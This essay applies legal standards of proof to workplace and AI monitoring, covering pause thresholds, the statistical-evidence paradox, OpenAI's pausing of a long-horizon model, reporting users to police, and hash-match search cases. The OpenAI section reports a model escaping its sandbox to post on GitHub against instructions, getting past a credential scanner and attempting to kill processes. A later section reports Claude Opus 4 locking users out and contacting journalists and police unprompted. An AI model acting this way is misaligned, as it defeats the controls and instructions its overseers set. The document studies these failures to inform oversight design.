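Courts set their standards of proof by similar reasoning. In *In re Winship* (1970), US Supreme Court Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that a civil court generally considers a mistaken verdict equally serious whichever side it favors, so a claimant needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction needs proof beyond a reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one.

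Judges rarely attach numbers to these standards, but many American federal judges did so for a survey that the law professor C. M. A. McCauliff published in 1982. The last column gives the ratio the threshold rule would imply.

| Standard | Typical use | Judges' average, roughly | Implied W : M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A brief police stop | 30% | 3 : 7 |
| Probable cause | An arrest or a search warrant | 45% | 9 : 11 |
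| More likely than not | Most civil claims | Just over 50% | 1 : 1 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Committing someone to a psychiatric hospital | 75% | 3 : 1 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | A criminal conviction | 90% | 9 : 1 |

Individual answers vary widely around the averages. *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) cites an earlier survey in which almost a third of judges equated "beyond a reasonable doubt" with certainty, while more than two thirds put it at 95% or less.

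A 1% threshold is far below even reasonable suspicion. That is acceptable for pausing software, but an employer that locked staff out of their accounts on a 2% chance of misconduct would almost always lock out innocent people.

The 90% threshold for dismissal, on the other hand, is higher than employment law usually requires. A British employer needs a genuine belief that the worker committed the misconduct, held on reasonable grounds after a reasonable investigation. Most American employers can dismiss someone without proving anything. An employer could also fairly object that 90% is too high for some jobs. In *Re B* (2008), a child-protection case, the House of Lords refused to raise the civil standard for serious allegations. The judge Brenda Hale pointed out that a wrong decision either way could do serious harm, by disrupting an innocent family or leaving a child in danger. A hospital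 that suspects a nurse of tampering with drugs has a similar problem, and a ratio near 1:1 might be right. For a warehouse worker suspected of idleness, 90% seems reasonable because keeping an idle worker does much less harm than wrongly dismissing someone.

### When to check further before acting

The threshold rule applies to the evidence an organisation already has. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) concerns how much more checking should come first.

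George Eldridge received federal disability benefits. In 1972 he told the authorities in a questionnaire that his condition had not improved, but they obtained medical reports, decided that his disability had ended and stopped paying him. He could have a full hearing only afterwards. The US Supreme Court held that this was constitutional, after weighing three factors:

1. The private interest that the decision affects.
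2. The risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong decision, and the probable value of additional safeguards.
3. The government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

These are close to the terms in Posner's test for whether an extra step is worth taking. The threshold rule also implies that checking is most valuable when the probability is close to the threshold. Without a check, the best choice is the option with the smaller expected loss, so a perfect check can reduce the expected loss by at most the smaller of $(1-p)W$ and $pM$. For withdrawing a model, with $W$ and $M$ equal to 1, that is 0.46 at a probability of 46% but only 0.02 at 2%. A company with one session that has been flagged twice should therefore rerun the model in a sealed environment before it decides.

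The majority thought Eldridge could wait for a hearing, partly because medical reports are fairly reliable and he would get back pay if he won. William Brennan, dissenting, noted that Eldridge had already lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, and that the family was sleeping in one bed. Back pay doesn't undo such harms, so an employer that suspends someone without pay should include them in $W$. Suspending the person on full pay transfers much of the cost to the employer, which is fairer when nobody yet knows what happened.

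### The gatecrasher paradox

The threshold rule treats a 90% probability the same way wherever it comes from, but most people don't. *Statistical evidence and individual litigants* (Pundik, 2008) describes a football match with 1,000 spectators and only 100 tickets sold. The club sues one spectator for getting in without paying. It has no evidence about him except that nine out of ten people in the ground didn't pay. Finding him liable seems wrong, even though a witness who is right nine times out of ten would seem acceptable. If the statistics were enough, the club could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 100 who had paid.

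#### Thomson's causal account

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson used the example of a taxi that forces a driver, Mrs Smith, off the road at night. Mrs Smith can't see the taxi's colour, but Red Cab operates six of every ten taxis in town that night. The probability that a Red Cab taxi caused the accident is therefore 60%, which would be enough in a civil case.

Thomson suggests that what is missing is evidence with an appropriate causal connection to what happened. If a witness thought the taxi looked red, the taxi's being red would explain why. Evidence that Red Cab had given its drivers a party that turned into a drunken brawl would also help, because the party would explain why one of them was driving so badly. But Red Cab's share of the taxis neither explains the accident nor is explained by it.

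She objects only to some uses of statistics. For example, if an employer's workforce differs widely in racial make-up from the local population, this suggests that the employer intends to discriminate, which would explain both the statistics and its refusal to hire a particular applicant.

But Thomson also has to explain why a causal connection matters if it doesn't make the conclusion more probable. She compares a verdict with telling someone "I know". Suppose Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery, and Alfred says he knows they will lose and tells Bert to throw them away. Bert can complain even if the tickets do lose, because Alfred invited him to rely on a gamble. Thomson calls what people lose by relying on something false their "mistake-loss", and what they lose by failing to rely on something true their "omission-loss". These are close to $W$ and $M$, and she agrees that the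 speaker must be surer when the mistake-loss greatly exceeds the omission-loss. But on her account the speaker must be sure of having some guarantee of the truth, and a high probability alone doesn't provide one.

#### The Sensitivity account

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, explain the paradox with a different condition. A belief has *Sensitivity* if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. (The capital letter distinguishes this from a monitor's sensitivity.)

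In one example, two people hold lottery tickets. The first owner's ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of having won, and he hasn't seen the result. The second owner has read the winning numbers in a newspaper, and they don't match hers. Because the newspaper might contain a misprint, her ticket also has a one-in-a-million chance of having won. Most people think that only the second owner knows her ticket lost. If it had won, the newspaper would probably have printed her numbers, whereas the first owner would believe his ticket had lost even if it had won.

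The football spectator is like the first ticket. If he had paid, the statistics would have been practically the same and the court would still have found against him. But a video of him climbing the fence probably wouldn't exist if he had paid.

Enoch and colleagues then ask why a court should care about this. They think that courts should not sacrifice accuracy for knowledge. They compare two legal systems that you could choose for your children. In one, courts convict only when they know that someone is guilty, and in the other, they convict fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues would choose the second, and they call preferring the first a kind of "epistemological fetishism".

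Their case for caution about statistics rests instead on incentives, and adapts an argument that the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico made about evidence of bad character. If a fan outside the ground knows that 98% of the crowd hasn't paid and that courts convict on such figures, the law gives him no reason to buy a ticket, because he will be convicted either way. An employer that dismissed a whole shift because 90% of it had falsified hours would likewise give the honest workers no reason to stay honest.

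#### Replies

Enoch and colleagues reject Thomson's account because it relies on a causal theory of knowledge that few philosophers still accept, and because it assumes that the law should care about knowledge. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, Blome-Tillmann offers counterexamples to both accounts and argues that both implausibly rule out a wrongful conviction for which nobody is at fault. Michael Pardo thinks the important condition is instead safety, which roughly means that the belief could not easily have been wrong. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019), Enoch and Spectre defend their view against Pardo and doubt that safety has much value here.

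Others think the paradox gives courts no good reason to reject statistics. Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argues that statistical evidence can be enough even for a criminal conviction. Ross (2021), in *Justice in epistemic gaps*, focuses on the injured person. Sometimes several companies could have caused the harm and nobody can discover which one did. If courts insist on individual evidence in such cases, the victim gets nothing. California's Supreme Court faced this problem in 1980 with a drug that many companies had sold in the same form decades earlier, and it let claimants recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share.

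Ross's argument is persuasive for compensation, which a court can divide among the possible culprits. It doesn't help much with dismissal or a permanent ban, which can't be divided. For those decisions, the incentive argument is the most useful because it doesn't depend on settling what knowledge is. An employer should require both a high probability that the worker is responsible and evidence that would probably have been different if the worker had behaved differently.

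### Flags and risk scores

A flag on observed conduct usually passes that second test. In the session example, if the session had been innocent, the monitor would have flagged it just 0.5% of the time. But only 1.9% of its flags were correct, so passing the test is not enough for a finding.

A predictive risk score can have the opposite problem. Suppose a company buys software that uses employees' job, department, length of service and debts to predict who will leak data. Of the employees with the highest score, 92% turn out to have leaked something. That is above the 90% threshold for dismissal, but each of them would have had the same score without leaking anything. Dismissing people for a high score would also give high scorers less reason to behave well.

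The company may still use the score for precautions that do little harm to an innocent employee, such as removing her access to files she doesn't need. Enoch and colleagues accept that there is nothing suspicious about relying on statistics for some precautions.

The two accounts can give different results for parts of a risk score. On Thomson's account, a large debt might be the right kind of evidence, because it could help explain why someone sold data. On the Sensitivity account it is weaker evidence, because the employee would have had the debt whether or not they sold data. Enoch and colleagues concede that their incentive argument also seems to count against evidence of motive, although most people don't find such evidence very troubling. An investigator can reasonably use a motive to decide where to look, and base the finding on what the employee did.

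Even when a flag is based on observed conduct, its precision depends partly on statistics about other people. In the earlier example of two departments, the same monitor had a precision of 66% where misconduct was more common and 16% where it was rarer. Two employees could trigger identical flags, and the threshold rule would treat one more harshly because of how her colleagues behave. *The Blue Bus Paradox is not about Statistics* (2026) argues that the debate is about which starting probabilities the law may use. It proposes admitting only frequencies that track a stable causal disposition of the person or system. That test would exclude a department's rate of misconduct, which doesn't track any one employee's disposition.

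Ignoring base rates would be worse, because reviewers would go back to treating a 1.9% flag as strong evidence. A company can use the base rate to decide how much checking a flag needs, then ask whether the evidence about this employee would support the same finding if she worked in the other department. Some guilty people in the worse department would escape, which would make the findings less accurate, but an honest employee there would not lose her job because of her colleagues.

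This problem mostly disappears for AI models. Every run of the same version uses the same weights, so the version's record in other runs is good evidence of a stable disposition. Withdrawing the version is a precaution about future runs and doesn't require blaming any particular run.

### Who may take each step

Strong proof doesn't give a person authority to act on it. An analyst who is 99% sure that a colleague stole data still shouldn't be able to dismiss him. The table extends the model authorisation for the 400-person company.

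| Step | Proof | Who decides | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing an agent's session | A flag, if the monitor's measured precision is above the threshold | The monitor or any analyst | The head of security decides the same day whether it restarts |
| Locking a worker's account | A flag, after a quick check of the log | An analyst | After 24 hours |
| Suspending a worker on full pay | Specific grounds for suspicion, and a risk of harm or lost evidence if she stays | A senior manager outside her team | After 10 working days, unless a different manager renews it |
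| Withdrawing a model | More likely than not that it is unsafe for its task | The head of security | When it passes a test related to the reason for withdrawal |
| Dismissing a worker | About 90%, with corroborated evidence of what she did | A manager who neither investigated nor suspended her | Only if an appeal succeeds |
| Telling anyone outside | Depends on the recipient and the danger | The company's chief lawyer | Nobody can recall it |

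The law may restrict these choices. The EU's Platform Work Directive, for example, requires a human to make any decision to suspend a platform worker's account, so a delivery company could not let its AI monitor make that decision.

#### Separating the investigator from the decider

An investigator decides which records to request and which explanations to pursue. If she also decides the outcome, nobody independent checks whether she looked in the right places. She may also find it hard to reject a case she has spent two weeks building. Someone reading the file for the first time can more easily notice that a phone record is missing and send the file back.

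The code of practice on workplace discipline from Acas, a British public body, recommends that different people carry out the investigation and the disciplinary hearing where practicable. American constitutional law is less strict. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a medical board did not violate due process merely by both investigating a doctor and deciding his case. The Acas approach is better for cases that start with an AI monitor's flag, because the flag gives the investigator an answer before the investigation begins. A firm with six employees may have nobody else to hold the hearing, but it can pay an outsider to read the file before it dismisses someone.

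A manager who has suspended someone has a reason to want the suspension to look justified, so she shouldn't also make the finding in the case. Similarly, the team waiting for an AI agent's work shouldn't decide whether to restart the agent.

#### Expiry and review

An interim measure should end automatically on a fixed date unless someone renews it, so that it doesn't continue just because a busy manager hasn't lifted it.

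The threshold rule also gives a reason to require stronger evidence each time a suspension is renewed. Suppose the first week of a wrongful suspension causes one unit of harm and the eighth causes nine, because by then colleagues assume the worker is guilty and her clients have found someone else. If each week prevents nine units of harm when the suspicion is right, the threshold rises from 10% in the first week to 50% in the eighth, so the evidence that justified suspending her may be too weak to justify renewal.

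Review also has to happen before the measure ends. In 1976 a racehorse tested positive for a drug after finishing second in New York. Under state rules, its trainer, John Barchi, was presumed responsible, and officials suspended him for 15 days. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a test result could justify a suspension before any hearing. But it also held that New York's failure to guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards was unconstitutional, because a trainer could serve the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it.

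At each review, the reviewer should ask what the investigation has found since the last one and whether a milder measure would now be enough. An employee suspended because she might delete records could return once IT has copied them.

### How OpenAI paused and restored a model

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of an interim measure. OpenAI had developed a model that could work alone for very long periods, and staff were using it under monitoring. In one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but the task instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing software. The model spent an hour getting out of its sandbox and posted them on GitHub. In another case, it got past a scanner that had blocked it from using a credential, and told the user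 it was doing so.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model. The transcripts showed what had happened, so proof was hardly an issue. A pause can do little to undo what a model has already done, though. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other people had already seen the model's method, and several later record-breaking entries used it.

During the pause, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks. It also built a monitor that reads the whole session, because steps that each look harmless can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alert was false.

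To decide whether to restore access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention several weeks later. Tying the end of a pause to the problem that caused it is the right approach, and most companies could do the same.

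But some of the missed cases seem to count as minor mainly because the model's actions failed. In one, the model ran a command that would have tried to end every process it could on a machine, but the command timed out. A company deciding whether to restart a model should judge what the model tried to do as well as what happened. The tests also concentrated on problems OpenAI already knew about. thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, welcomed the pause but warned that a developer is "sitting on a time bomb" if it keeps patching individual failures without finding their cause.

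After a suspected breach of a security boundary, restarting the session should require approval from a second person who doesn't depend on the result. The user often knows what permission the agent had, which helps in deciding whether to restart, but also wants the work finished.

#### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI adopted a procedure closer to this after its models entered Hugging Face's systems. As *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes it, a likely violation of a critical security boundary sends an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. Whoever wants the run to continue therefore bears the burden of proof, which makes sense when the threshold for a pause is near 1%.

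OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up concerning activity. If a pause takes another half hour, the agent could keep running for about an hour. In that time it could copy every password it can reach, whereas a human employee might not do much harm.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a newer system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, reports that OpenAI built it partly because an earlier alert had not led to the expected stop. OpenAI's monitors can now either raise an alert or pause a task directly, depending on the risk, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026). This division is sensible if the most dangerous actions trigger the direct pause, because the 30-minute wait would otherwise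 defeat the system's purpose. The system also blocks the models if it fails, so a fault could stop all of OpenAI's frontier research. That is a large $W$, but a developer that fears losing control of a model should probably accept it.

Restarting was slower and more selective. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI checked each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced this in August.

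The monitoring that OpenAI provides for customers' agents can stop a conversation, but OpenAI offers no general way to resume one. The same guide says that a flag doesn't establish that anyone broke a rule. A customer whose agent did nothing wrong may therefore permanently lose a conversation because of a flag. Letting an authorised person resume it after a recorded review would make the stop a proper interim measure.

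### Whether a monitor may report outside the organisation

Some AI monitors could email a regulator or a newspaper as easily as they pause a session. In May 2025, Anthropic reported on tests in which researchers gave Claude Opus 4 email access, told it to act boldly and showed it apparent wrongdoing. The model sometimes locked users out of systems or wrote to journalists and law enforcement.

The argument for allowing external reporting is that internal reporting fails when the person who receives the report is the wrongdoer. If the head of security is selling customer data, alerting the head of security achieves nothing. Many countries protect human employees who go to a regulator in such cases, and a monitor may detect evidence that no employee will see.

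But a false outside report can do great harm and can't be taken back. The monitor in the session example would make about 5,000 false accusations a year. A better monitor would make fewer, but it would still have trouble distinguishing real fraud from a training exercise or from documents forged to make it report a rival. A human whistleblower can ask colleagues for context and be held accountable for a false report. If thousands of companies use the same model, the same mistake could affect them all.

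In October 2024 the London Fire Brigade stopped sending crews to automatic alarms in most commercial buildings during the day unless someone confirms a fire, because fewer than 1% of those alarms had turned out to be fires. If most reports from AI monitors are wrong, a regulator might well stop reading them, including the correct ones.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to rule out, for now, reporting serious human misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, though it accepts that such reporting could in principle be justified. It gives three reasons: Claude's judgement isn't good enough, mistakes could be very harmful, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. That seems right. If the danger comes from an agent, the monitor can usually pause it first. The pause prevents most of the remaining harm, so waiting an hour for a person to decide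 whom to tell does much less harm. Under the threshold rule, pausing the agent lowers $M$ for the outside report, which raises the proof the report needs.

A pause doesn't help when the wrongdoer is an executive, so the company should set up a second route in advance. Flags about the head of security, for example, would go straight to a board member or to an outside auditor with a duty of confidentiality. The monitor would send the flag automatically, but only to that named recipient, who would investigate and decide whether to tell anyone else. The executives being monitored should not be able to switch this route off. If legislators don't trust companies to provide such a route, they could require a direct connection to a regulator, with staff to check the flags and penalties for misusing what they contain.

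## Reporting a user to the police

Even if a monitor is not allowed to contact the police by itself, the company that runs it sometimes has to decide whether to contact them. Its staff can take longer to decide than software would, but they usually know little about the user.

### Tumbler Ridge and OpenAI's test

In June 2025 OpenAI banned the flagged account but told nobody outside the company. Police say that on 10 February 2026 the account's holder shot her mother and stepbrother at home, then killed an educational assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at her former school. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports these events.

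OpenAI has since loosened the "credible and imminent planning" test that it applied to the account. O'Leary (2026), the OpenAI vice president who wrote to the Canadian minister after the attack, said that specialists in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement helped revise the test. OpenAI may now refer a user to the police even if the user never discusses the target, means or timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if the company discovered it today.

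The test OpenAI published in April 2026 still requires an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. But someone who writes obsessively about shooting people without mentioning a place or a date might meet it, even though they probably would not have met the old test.

O'Leary said OpenAI adopted the new criteria "several months" before her letter of 26 February, so they may have been in force before the attack. She did not say whether OpenAI had reviewed the accounts it banned under the old criteria. A company that lowers its reporting threshold should review the cases that narrowly missed the old one, which takes little work because staff have already read them.

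The ban didn't keep the user off ChatGPT either. After her name became public, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, and it then shared that account with the police. If a company bans a dangerous user without referring her to the police, there may be nobody watching her, especially if she moves to another company's service.

In April OpenAI described its review in stages:

1. Automated systems look for signs of a violation. They include classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), reasoning models and blocklists.
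2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged material with the surrounding conversation and looks for patterns over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on.
3. If the user has committed a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately, including to the user's other accounts.
4. A small number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, which assesses the risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
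5. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

This order is sensible because the police hear only about cases that people have examined. But OpenAI gave no figures for how many accounts reach each stage or how many referrals turn out to be justified, so outsiders can't tell how well the stages work.

OpenAI also has options short of calling the police. If reviewers see signs of acute distress in a teenager, it may notify parents who have linked their account to the teenager's. In April it was preparing to let adults name a trusted contact. Either measure could help someone in distress, though a relative may be the person in danger.

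### The lawsuits

British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. The province wants money for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care, and an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. It alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. Bot Mutiny reports that the province bases this allegation on whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. Thirty plaintiffs, including survivors, joined earlier legal action over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, bringing it to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

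If the allegation is true, the leaders' reasons matter a great deal. They may have wanted to treat the account like hundreds of similar ones, or they may have feared bad publicity. A written reason from June 2025 would help to settle this, as would the conversations themselves. However, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the conversations with the province.

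Courts will also have to decide whether OpenAI had any duty to warn. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A chatbot company may know less about a user than a therapist knows about a patient, because it may have only a few typed messages. The therapist in *Tarasoff* had told the campus police, who questioned the patient and released him, and he later killed the woman he had threatened.

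The EU's Digital Services Act already requires services that host users' content to inform the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It isn't clear that this duty covers a private conversation with a chatbot.

### How low the threshold should be

Any test short of reporting everyone will miss somebody, so missing a killer doesn't by itself show that OpenAI's first test was too strict. A fairer way to judge the test is by how many other accounts looked the same in June 2025. If there were three, OpenAI should probably have reported all four, but if there were 5,000, the decision was much harder.

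People who know how a case ended are bad at judging whether the user should have been reported. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who knew the outcome of an event thought it had been more predictable than people who didn't. OpenAI could reduce this bias by removing the names from the June 2025 conversations, mixing them with 50 similar cases and asking reviewers who don't recognise the conversations which cases they would refer to the police.

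Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of those users will later attack someone (these numbers are invented).

| | Strict test | Looser test | Added by the looser test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users reported | 200 | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Future attackers among them | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Share who are future attackers | 1% | 0.2% | 0.11% |

The company should judge the looser test by the 1,800 extra reports, of which one in 900 concerns a future attacker. Under the threshold rule, those reports are worth making if a correct one prevents at least 899 times as much harm as a mistaken one causes. Even a correct report may not prevent an attack, as *Tarasoff* shows. If the police can stop only one in four of the attacks they hear about, an attack has to be about 3,600 times as bad as a mistaken report for the extra reports to be worth making.

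A killing is easily that much worse than a visit from an officer trained in mental health, but it may not be that much worse than an armed raid on an innocent family, in which somebody could die. The right threshold for reporting therefore depends heavily on how the police respond to reports, and a company should find out how they respond before it sets the threshold. It could agree with the police on two kinds of referral, one for emergencies and one asking for a quiet check.

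The best argument for a lower threshold is that the police may know things the company doesn't, such as earlier visits to the address, a gun in the house or a complaint from a school. A report that proves little by itself could matter a lot to an officer who has this information.

If a provider can report users to the police, people who have violent thoughts and want help may stop telling a chatbot about them or move to an unmonitored service. That would harm them and reduce the number of real attackers the monitor can detect.

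OpenAI's looser test seems right if people review every case and the police can respond gently. Reporting every banned account would not be right, because in the example it would add another 8,000 reports and find one more attacker.

### Meta's reports

American child-abuse investigators already struggle with too many reports. Newser's *US Child Abuse Investigators* summarises a February 2026 Guardian report in which investigators complained that Meta's automated tools were sending them "junk". An agent testified in New Mexico's trial against Meta that the tips his department received from the company had doubled between 2024 and 2025. Many lacked the images, videos or text that investigators needed, or didn't describe a crime at all.

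Meta replied that it works closely with law enforcement and labels its reports so investigators can see which are urgent. The labels help investigators sort reports, but they don't supply a picture that is missing from a report.

The agent testified in a case his own state had brought, and his evidence doesn't establish what share of Meta's tips are useless. Still, investigators have little reason to complain about tips that help them.

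The increase seems to follow a 2024 law that widened what platforms must report. Officers suspect that Meta has its AI flag too much in order to avoid penalties. A large platform that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can face a fine of up to $850,000 the first time under that law. A useless report costs the platform almost nothing, so it has a reason to report almost anything, however precise its monitor is.

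Useless reports can also keep police from finding useful ones. Suppose a police unit has time to read 100 tips a week, and 40 of the 100 it receives are useful. The next year it receives 200 a week, of which 50 are useful. If it still reads 100, chosen without knowing which are useful, it will find only about 25 useful tips a week, so the police will discover fewer real crimes even though the platform has reported more.

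### Private searches and matched files

The leading American cases on automated reports are about child sexual abuse images. Federal law requires companies to report any such images they know about to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes reports to the police, but doesn't require them to search for the images. Google made 547,875 of these reports in 2020.

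Many reports start with a *hash*, a short string of characters that software calculates from a file's contents. A Google reviewer looks at an image, decides that it is illegal and adds its hash to a list. If another user uploads a file with the same hash, Google's software treats it as a copy. Google sometimes reports the copy without anyone opening it, and courts disagree about whether the police then need a warrant to open it.

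The answer depends on the *private search doctrine*. The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrain private companies, so the police may repeat a company's search without a warrant as long as they don't go further than it did. Two Supreme Court cases mark the limits:

- In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express staff opened a damaged parcel and found white powder. A federal agent could look again without a warrant because there was a "virtual certainty" that he would find nothing else of significance.
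- In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a company received boxes of films by mistake. Its staff read the explicit labels but did not watch the films, so the FBI needed a warrant to watch them.

Courts that don't require a warrant compare a match to opening the parcel. Three federal appeals courts have taken this view: the Fifth Circuit in *Reddick* (2018), the Sixth in *Miller* (2020) and the Eleventh in *United States v. Brillhart* (9 July 2026). The Eleventh Circuit's judges reasoned that a hash isn't a label, because software computes it from the picture's own data. A person had already viewed an identical file, and a computer is less likely than a person to confuse two images.

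The Ninth Circuit in *Wilson* (2021), the Second in *Maher* (2024) and the Fourth in *Lowers* (2026) required a warrant to open the file, because an officer who opens it learns exactly what it shows, while the company's report gives only a match and a category. These courts also held that privacy rights are personal, so a reviewer who looks at one person's copy doesn't end another person's privacy in their own copy. *United States v. Braun* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, quotes the Ninth Circuit's example of police who search a house and find documents, along with a note that a neighbour has the same ones. The police still need a warrant to take the neighbour's copies.

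The Eleventh Circuit is probably right that opening an exact copy reveals very little that someone at the company didn't already know. But the other courts reply, with good reason, that the police can easily get a warrant. In Hall Approved's *United States v. Maher*, the judges wrote that the match "may well have established probable cause" for one. In May 2026 another appeals court held that a match "amply supports" a warrant even if no officer has viewed the file, according to Devin's Digest (2026), a blog that summarises cases. Applying for warrants would take time, but the police wouldn't need one for every report because they don't pursue them all.

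State courts face the same problem. In January 2026, Wisconsin's Supreme Court sided with the police, and Justice Susan Crawford warned that the decision "sanctions greater government intrusion in reliance on private companies' technological tools", according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026).

#### Terms of service as consent

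Some judges would avoid the question by relying on the terms of service. In *United States v. Blocker* (2026), the Seventh Circuit held that Adam Blocker had consented by accepting Dropbox's terms, even though few people read such contracts. The terms let the company examine his files for illegal use and disclose them for several purposes.

The Fourth Circuit had rejected a similar argument in *Lowers*. It compared the user to a hotel guest, who expects housekeeping to come in but doesn't expect the police to search the room (*United States v. Lowers*, FindLaw). This analogy seems closer to what users believe. Blocker's terms were broader, though, because they mentioned disclosure to others as well as scanning.

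### A breach doesn't usually exclude the evidence

The police have mostly kept their evidence even where judges thought they should have asked for a warrant.

| Case | Warrant needed to open the matched file? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *Reddick*, Fifth Circuit | No | Allowed |
| *Miller*, Sixth Circuit | No | Allowed |
| *Brillhart*, Eleventh Circuit | No | Allowed |
| *Wilson*, Ninth Circuit | Yes | Excluded |
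| *Maher*, Second Circuit | Yes | Allowed under the good-faith exception |
| *Lowers*, Fourth Circuit | Yes | Allowed because its link to the breach was too weak |
| *Johnson*, D.C. Circuit | Not decided | Allowed |
| *Braun*, Seventh Circuit | Not decided | Excluded at first, then allowed on appeal |

In *Lowers*, Google matched 156 files. A reviewer opened 31 of them and confirmed they were illegal. The report identified the files nobody had opened, but a detective opened at least three of those without a warrant. She could have avoided the breach by opening only files the reviewer had already seen. The court still allowed the evidence behind the charges because officers found it on other devices months later, after the suspect agreed to a search of his phone and laptop.

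The D.C. Circuit's decision in *United States v. Johnson* (31 July 2026) falls outside the split because the match may not have been exact. Google's video tool also flags clips that contain only part of a known video or a slightly altered version. Google had sent 19 reports covering about 220 of Stephen Johnson's files, and nobody at the company had viewed any of the files.

A detective opened three or four of the files. A prosecutor then told him to apply for a warrant, and he did so without using anything he had seen. The magistrate judge found enough evidence for a warrant but refused to issue one, because he thought the detective didn't need it. The detective then opened the rest.

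The appeals judges knew of no court that had applied the private search doctrine to an inexact match, and they declined to do so themselves. They assumed that the detective had breached the Fourth Amendment but allowed the evidence because he had relied in good faith on a judge's decision that was independent of the first viewing. They counted five other appeals courts, three of which required a warrant. They left out *Brillhart*, which the Eleventh Circuit had decided three weeks earlier. It did not require a warrant, so the split is three to three.

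*Braun* briefly reached the opposite result. Microsoft and Google had sent four reports about two images from one internet address in Wisconsin. An agent viewed both images without a warrant, described them in his application to search Peter Braun's home and found evidence that Braun had recorded abuse of children online. In September 2025 the district judge excluded that evidence. He thought that officers should get a warrant when the law is unsettled and nothing is urgent. He also refused to count the hash match in support of the search, because the application never explained hash matching.

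The Seventh Circuit reversed that decision on 20 August 2026. LAW.co's *United States v. Peter J. Braun* (2026) reproduces the opinion, in which the judges thought the application was sufficient even without the agent's descriptions. The companies' earlier reports had been accurate, one file had an incriminating name, and Braun's son had told a teacher years before that his father was chatting online with very young girls. The judges did not rule on whether the agent had needed a warrant to view the images, although one wrote separately that he had not needed one.

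The government conceded in *Braun* that a report alone isn't enough to justify searching a house, so the reversal depended on what else the agent had found. The four reports were good evidence that someone at that address had uploaded the images, but they weren't fully independent. If the companies' lists came from the same source, one mistaken label could have produced all four.

Officers will find it harder to rely on good faith as more courts rule. A detective in New York who opens a matched file today can't easily argue that the law is unclear, because *Maher* settled it there.

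### Why a match is stronger than a guess

A false match between two different files is extremely rare, but courts quote very different figures for it. The Eleventh Circuit cites both "less than one in one billion" and one in about 9.2 quintillion. Suppose a company compares 10 billion uploads with a list of a million known images. That is

$$10^{10} \times 10^{6} = 10^{16}$$

comparisons. If one in a billion went wrong, there would be 10 million false matches. At one in 9.2 quintillion, there would be about a 0.1% chance of even one. An organisation that relies on matches should know which figure applies to its own system. In *Lowers*, the court had no evidence at all about how often Google's matching was wrong.

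The label on the original image can also be wrong. If a reviewer labeled a legal picture illegal, the software will accurately match every copy and report everyone who has one. A second reviewer should therefore check each image before it goes on the list.

A classifier estimates whether a new picture resembles the illegal ones in its training data. It can catch abuse that nobody has seen before, which a hash can't, because a hash needs a known original to compare with. But if the classifier wrongly flagged only one innocent picture in a million, it would still flag about 10,000 innocent pictures among the 10 billion uploads.

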